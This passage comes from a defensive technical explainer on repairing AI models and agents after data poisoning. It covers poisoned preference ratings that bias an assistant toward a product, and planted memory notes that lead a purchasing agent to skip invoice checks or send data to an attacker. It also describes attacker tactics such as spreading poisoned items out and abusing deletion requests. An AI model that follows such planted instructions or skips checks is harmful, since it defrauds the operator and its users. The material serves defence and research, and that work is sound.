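Source labels are lost once a rating is trained into a model's weights, so an operator who discovers attack A too late has to repair the model some other way. The operator has to notice that something is wrong, find the data responsible, and remove its effect while keeping what the system learned from honest users. An operator can sometimes skip the search for the data by restoring the previous version of the model, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update. This was practical because the fault was only a few days old.

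### Noticing a poisoned memory from tool calls

Release tests and monitors are the main way to notice a change in the weights. For memory, *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) studied whether the order of an agent's tool calls could reveal attacks in which a poisoned memory makes the agent send emails or documents to the attacker. If the agent can get the attacker's address only by calling a memory tool, that call must appear in the log before the sending call, as it did in all 289 successful attacks that met this condition.

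But agents also look things up before sending an email for harmless reasons. In tests with 13 models, the same order appeared in 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless sessions. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of the alarms would be real. Checking the recipient alone flagged all 129 legitimate emails to other businesses, and the two checks together still flagged 45%. A June 2026 version of the paper recommended the tool-call order as a first filter, but Leong has since withdrawn that recommendation.

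The method also fails when software puts memories into the context without a tool call, as HERMES does at the start of each session. An operator can fix this by logging automatic retrieval as a separate event. Even then, the order of calls would not reveal attack B, because the purchasing agent looks up a supplier and pays an invoice whether or not its notes are poisoned. The log is more useful after someone discovers the attack, when the company needs to list the payments made after a planted note was retrieved.

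### Finding the data responsible

For attack A, it is impractical to measure the effect of one rating by retraining the model without it. If 250 ratings together shift the model's answers by 2.5 percentage points, one rating accounts for about 0.01 points. A tester would need about 200 million answers from each version of the model to detect that, and would have to repeat the experiment for every suspect rating.

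Researchers therefore estimate the effect instead. An influence function estimates how a model's behavior would change if one training item counted slightly less. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses such functions to find poisoned items so an operator can remove their effect. Tracing can help when many items contribute to a clear fault. For example, Xiao and Aranguri's method reduced the formatting fault in OLMo 2, but only by removing 30,000 training pairs.

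Even a perfect estimate would not identify attack A's ratings. Of the 5,000 ratings on the attacker's kind of product, 2,625 favor the product and push the model in the same direction, but only 250 of those (9.5%) are poisoned. Discarding all 2,625 would leave only ratings against the product. If the operator knew that honest users were evenly split, it could restore the balance by discarding 250 favorable ratings at random, without finding the attacker. But it relies on the ratings to learn what users prefer, so it would not know the split in advance.

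Attack B is easier to trace because people can read the notes. Someone who discovers that the agent paid an unchecked invoice can read all the notes about that supplier, perhaps a dozen. Automatic tracing was less successful in tests from *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026). An auditing method that estimates each memory's effect removed only 31.1% of the faulty memories and used about ten model calls per case, even though it could consult the benchmark's check for correct answers.

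### Restoring an old checkpoint

Suppose an operator discovers attack A on day 100. The attacker's first rating arrived on day 1, so the newest clean checkpoint predates day 1. If the operator updates the model every five hours, it has produced about 480 checkpoints since then (100 × 24/5), and poisoned ratings have affected nearly all of them. Restoring the clean checkpoint discards what the model learned from 999,750 honest ratings, about 4,000 for each poisoned one. If the attacker had sent all 250 ratings on day 99, the operator would lose only about five checkpoints and 10,000 ratings.

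As a compromise, the operator could restore the checkpoint from day 50, but that model would already have learned from about 125 poisoned ratings, more than the 100 that had a measurable effect in *LLM Hypnosis*.

The operator also has to work out when the attack began. If a backdoor appeared suddenly, a tester could find the first bad checkpoint of the 480 in about nine tests by repeatedly checking the middle of the remaining range. But Attack A's effect grows slowly, and smaller shifts are harder to detect. Detecting the full shift of 2.5 points takes about 3,200 answers per checkpoint, while detecting half that shift takes 12,800 and a tenth of it takes 320,000. The search would therefore find roughly when the shift became measurable, which could be weeks after the attack began.

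### Retraining without the poisoned data

An operator who knows which ratings are poisoned can restore the clean checkpoint and retrain on the rest. Repeating a training run exactly is difficult because the result also depends on how the software groups items into batches, which random numbers it draws and the order in which it adds numbers. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a system that records these details during the original training. To remove an item, the system restores a checkpoint from before the item's first use and repeats the training with a zero-weight dummy in its place, so all other items stay in their original batches.

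In tests on three models, the largest with 2.8 billion weights, the method produced exactly the same weights as a separate run in which the removed items had no effect on training. The two runs used mostly the same code, so an error in that code could have affected both. Each test ran on a single processor, whereas developers train large assistants on many at once.

The computing cost depends on when the first bad item appears. If *m* bad items are scattered at random through one pass over the data, the expected share of the training that the operator must repeat is about

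*m*/(*m* + 1)

This assumes a checkpoint immediately before the first bad item. Removing one bad item means repeating half of the training on average, removing 20 means repeating 95.2%, and removing Attack A's 250 ratings means repeating about 99.6%. In the test on the largest model, where the removed items made up 5% of the data, replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training. An attacker can force the operator to repeat almost all of the training by spreading the ratings out, which takes no extra effort.

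Replay also takes time, during which the live model may keep learning. If each of the 480 updates takes an hour to compute, replaying them takes 20 days. In that time, the live model goes through another 96 updates, which the operator also has to replay. The replay would catch up with the live model after about 25 days.

Exact replay still doesn't produce the model that would have existed without the attack. As attack A progressed, the assistant favored the product more often, and honest users rated those answers. Removing the attacker's 250 ratings leaves the honest users' conversations in the data. The effect is probably small when the preference is slight, but it could matter for a model like Cursor's that trains on its own recent outputs.

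### Training in separable parts

An operator can reduce the computation needed for later retraining by training in separate parts from the beginning. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed this in 2021 as SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. As in partition aggregation, the operator trains a separate model on each group of data, here called a shard, and combines the models' answers. Within each shard, the operator adds the data in slices and saves a checkpoint after each slice. To remove an item, the operator retrains only the model for that item's shard, starting from the last checkpoint saved before the item was added.

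If an operator assigns accounts to 1,000 shards, Attack A's 50 accounts can affect at most 50 of them, so the operator has to retrain at most 5% of the models. Each account submits a rating every 20 days, so its first arrives around day 10 on average. The slices reduce retraining only slightly further, because about 90% of the training in each affected shard comes after that first rating.

With only 20 shards, the same 50 accounts would affect 18 or 19 of them on average, and the operator would have to retrain almost everything. SISA therefore saves the most retraining when there are many shards, but the drawbacks of partition aggregation are also greatest then. According to Abdullah X, newer designs avoid training a full model for each shard by isolating the data in small added components or separate prompts.

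### Unlearning without full retraining

Approximate unlearning adjusts a trained model to try to remove the effect of certain items, using far less computation than retraining. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight such methods under generous conditions, giving each a complete list of the poisoned items and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. The models were also small: an image classifier and a 355-million-weight version of GPT-2 trained to judge film reviews.

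No method removed every kind of poisoning. In one test, an attack meant to cause general errors lowered the image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Further training on only clean data raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% reported for retraining. However, this method usually failed against attacks aimed at particular images. Gradient ascent, which reverses the training steps for the poisoned items, reduced accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

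Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for these failures, both supported by tests on simple linear models. Poisoned items move the weights further than the same number of ordinary items do, so moving them back takes more computation than the methods were given. Poisoned items also move the weights nearly at right angles to the direction clean data does, so more training on clean data barely reverses the change.

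Attack A might be easier to reverse because honest users also rate the product it promotes. In the simple model that learns the proportion of favorable ratings, 4,750 more honest ratings of the product would lower that proportion from 52.5% to 51.3%. But collecting them would take about another 100 days, and half of the attack's effect would remain.

Later evaluations are only slightly more encouraging. *MUBox* (2025) also gave unlearning methods the full list of poisoned items and found that success varied significantly with the type and setting of the attack. One method maintained the model's accuracy with 2,500 mislabeled images but not with 5,000. The larger change since 2024 is that exact replay now works on models with billions of weights, but it avoids the problems of approximate unlearning by repeating the training.

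An operator will rarely have a complete list of the poisoned data. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods quickly become less effective when the operator has identified less than 80% of the manipulated data. For attack A, 80% is 200 ratings, or 40 of the 50 accounts. An operator who found only 30 accounts would leave 100 poisoned ratings in the data. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) developed a method for incomplete lists that reduced the average accuracy lost to unlearning from 5.68% to 1.41%. They also point out that full retraining doesn't solve this problem, because the new model learns from the poisoned items that nobody found.

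### Repairing an agent's memory

Deleting a note is much easier than changing weights, but the agent may already have copied the note's content elsewhere. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that a summary can retain a deleted fact and a saved skill can retain the behavior that fact led to. A rollback will therefore miss any affected entry that the operator hasn't identified. Research on such repairs is recent. Of the 435 works covered by the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), only 27 offer any form of rollback, and the survey found none that reports how often recovery succeeds or what resources it requires.

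Uyar, in *Selective Revocation and Replay*, does report such results. The method relies on provenance records and works as follows:

1. Someone supplies the suspect items, such as a malicious document that the agent read.
2. The system revokes every saved memory that descends from them.
3. It replays the steps that wrote those memories, using only clean inputs, to recover any honest content.
4. If it can't separate the clean inputs from the poisoned ones, it restores an older checkpoint of the whole memory and replays everything after that point.

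The main test used eight task sequences, two kinds of memory and two versions of the attack, which gives 32 attacked histories. In each, an attacker plants an instruction in the first session and the agent learns honest facts in the second. After the repair, the third session tests whether the attack still works, and the fourth tests whether the agent remembers the honest facts. The results for openly worded attacks were:

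| Repair | Attack still works | Accuracy on honest facts | Model calls after discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 0% | 8 |
| Delete the suspects, revoke without replay, or reset everything | no | 0% | 8 |
| Full rollback and replay | no | 75% | 17 |
| Selective replay, memory of separate notes | no | 75% | 9 |
| Selective replay, memory kept as a running summary | no | 75% | 17 |

The agent made eight calls even without a repair, so with separate notes, selective replay added only one call, compared with nine for full rollback. With a running summary, selective replay saved no calls because it always had to fall back on full rollback. In six more runs with a real 14-billion-weight model and separate notes, selective replay stopped every attack and kept the honest facts.

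This small, single-author study used a fixed program instead of a language model in its main test, and Uyar gave the system the suspect items, usually a single malicious file. The subtler version of the attack had little lasting effect even without a repair, so the results are weak evidence about recovery from attack B, which spreads five harmless-looking statements across five documents.

Summaries are harder to repair because each one combines many sources. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent had to forget 1% of the turns in its conversations. This erased 73.0% of its derived memories when each memory summarized a whole session, but only 3.8% when each was based on four turns. The lower figure is about what would be expected by chance, since a memory based on four turns has a 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9% chance of including a forgotten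 one. An operator can make later repairs erase fewer memories by having the agent base each memory on only a few turns.

Wang and colleagues tested a similar repair on 150 cases in which a faulty memory had already caused a wrong answer. As in Uyar's study, the system knew which memories were faulty. It kept any affected conclusion that also had support from another source, then replayed only the steps needed for a correct answer. To test whether the repair lasted, they asked the last question again with the repaired memory. The final column of figures before the number of calls combines the two results they report:

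| Repair | Correct after repair | Of those, wrong when asked again | Correct both times | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset all memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 4.0 |
| Language model decides what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Selective replay | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 5.7 |
| Replay of every step that can be replayed | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 24.0 |

Selective replay was best at correcting the immediate answer, but replaying more steps was better at preventing the error from returning. An operator who checks only the repaired answer would therefore choose selective replay, the method that is worse at preventing the error from returning.

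The rule about support from another source also leaves the system vulnerable to attack B, because one supporting memory that nobody has identified as faulty is enough to keep a conclusion. If the company finds four of the five planted statements, the fifth can preserve the conclusion that the agent may skip the invoice check. Uyar's method would revoke the conclusion, but the agent might reach it again from any planted statements that remain.

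Some poisoned notes also contain information that the company needs. *memorywire* (2026) describes a recovery test with 30 poisoned entries, some of which combined a harmful instruction with a true fact from a trusted source. No automatic procedure removed these mixed entries without destroying the fact, so the proposed tool holds them for a person to review. Repairing the memory also can't reverse a payment. After attack B, the company would have to review every invoice from the supplier that the agent had paid without a check.

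### What to log, and for how long

All these repairs depend on records that the operator must create before anyone suspects an attack. To remove poisoned data from weights by exact replay, the operator needs:

- a checkpoint from before the first poisoned item, including the optimizer state (the running averages that the training algorithm uses to set its next step)
- the training items, with the account and arrival time of each
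- the order of the items in every batch, the random seeds and the learning rates
- the exact software versions and type of hardware

To repair memory, the operator needs a record of every entry's sources and later changes, everything the agent retrieved before each action, and the actions it took outside the system, such as sending payments and emails.

The batch records take little space. For the 2.8-billion-weight model, Abdullah X needed 4.1 megabytes for them and 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint. Keeping all 480 checkpoints from 100 days would take about 5.3 terabytes, and a large chat assistant would need far more. An operator who kept one checkpoint a week would store only about 15 and would replay at most one extra week of training.

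Keeping the data is harder to reconcile with privacy. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. Exact replay can work without the erased text by putting a dummy in its place. But the batch records may still contain an identifier for the person, and old checkpoints contain whatever the model learned from the text. Abdullah X suggests replacing identifiers with coded markers that only someone with a secret key can link to a person, but does not claim that replay satisfies the law.

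A fixed retention limit causes a different problem. If the operator deletes ratings after 30 days and discovers attack A on day 100, it can replay only the last 30 days. It must then either keep everything the model learned in the first 70 days, including from about 175 poisoned ratings, or lose what the model learned from about 700,000 honest ones. A longer limit would let the operator replay more honest ratings, but it would also mean storing more private conversations that someone could steal.

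Attackers can exploit deletion rights too. If an attacker asks the operator to erase an account's ratings after the model has learned from them, the erasure removes evidence needed to trace the attack. *Hidden Poison* describes an attack on image classifiers in which the attacker submits items that have little effect together, then requests the deletion of some of them. Once the operator removes those items and updates the model, the remaining ones cause the error the attacker wanted. An operator should therefore rerun its release tests after a deletion, as it would after learning from new data. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes poisoned data that slows certain unlearning methods, so that each deletion request takes more computing time.
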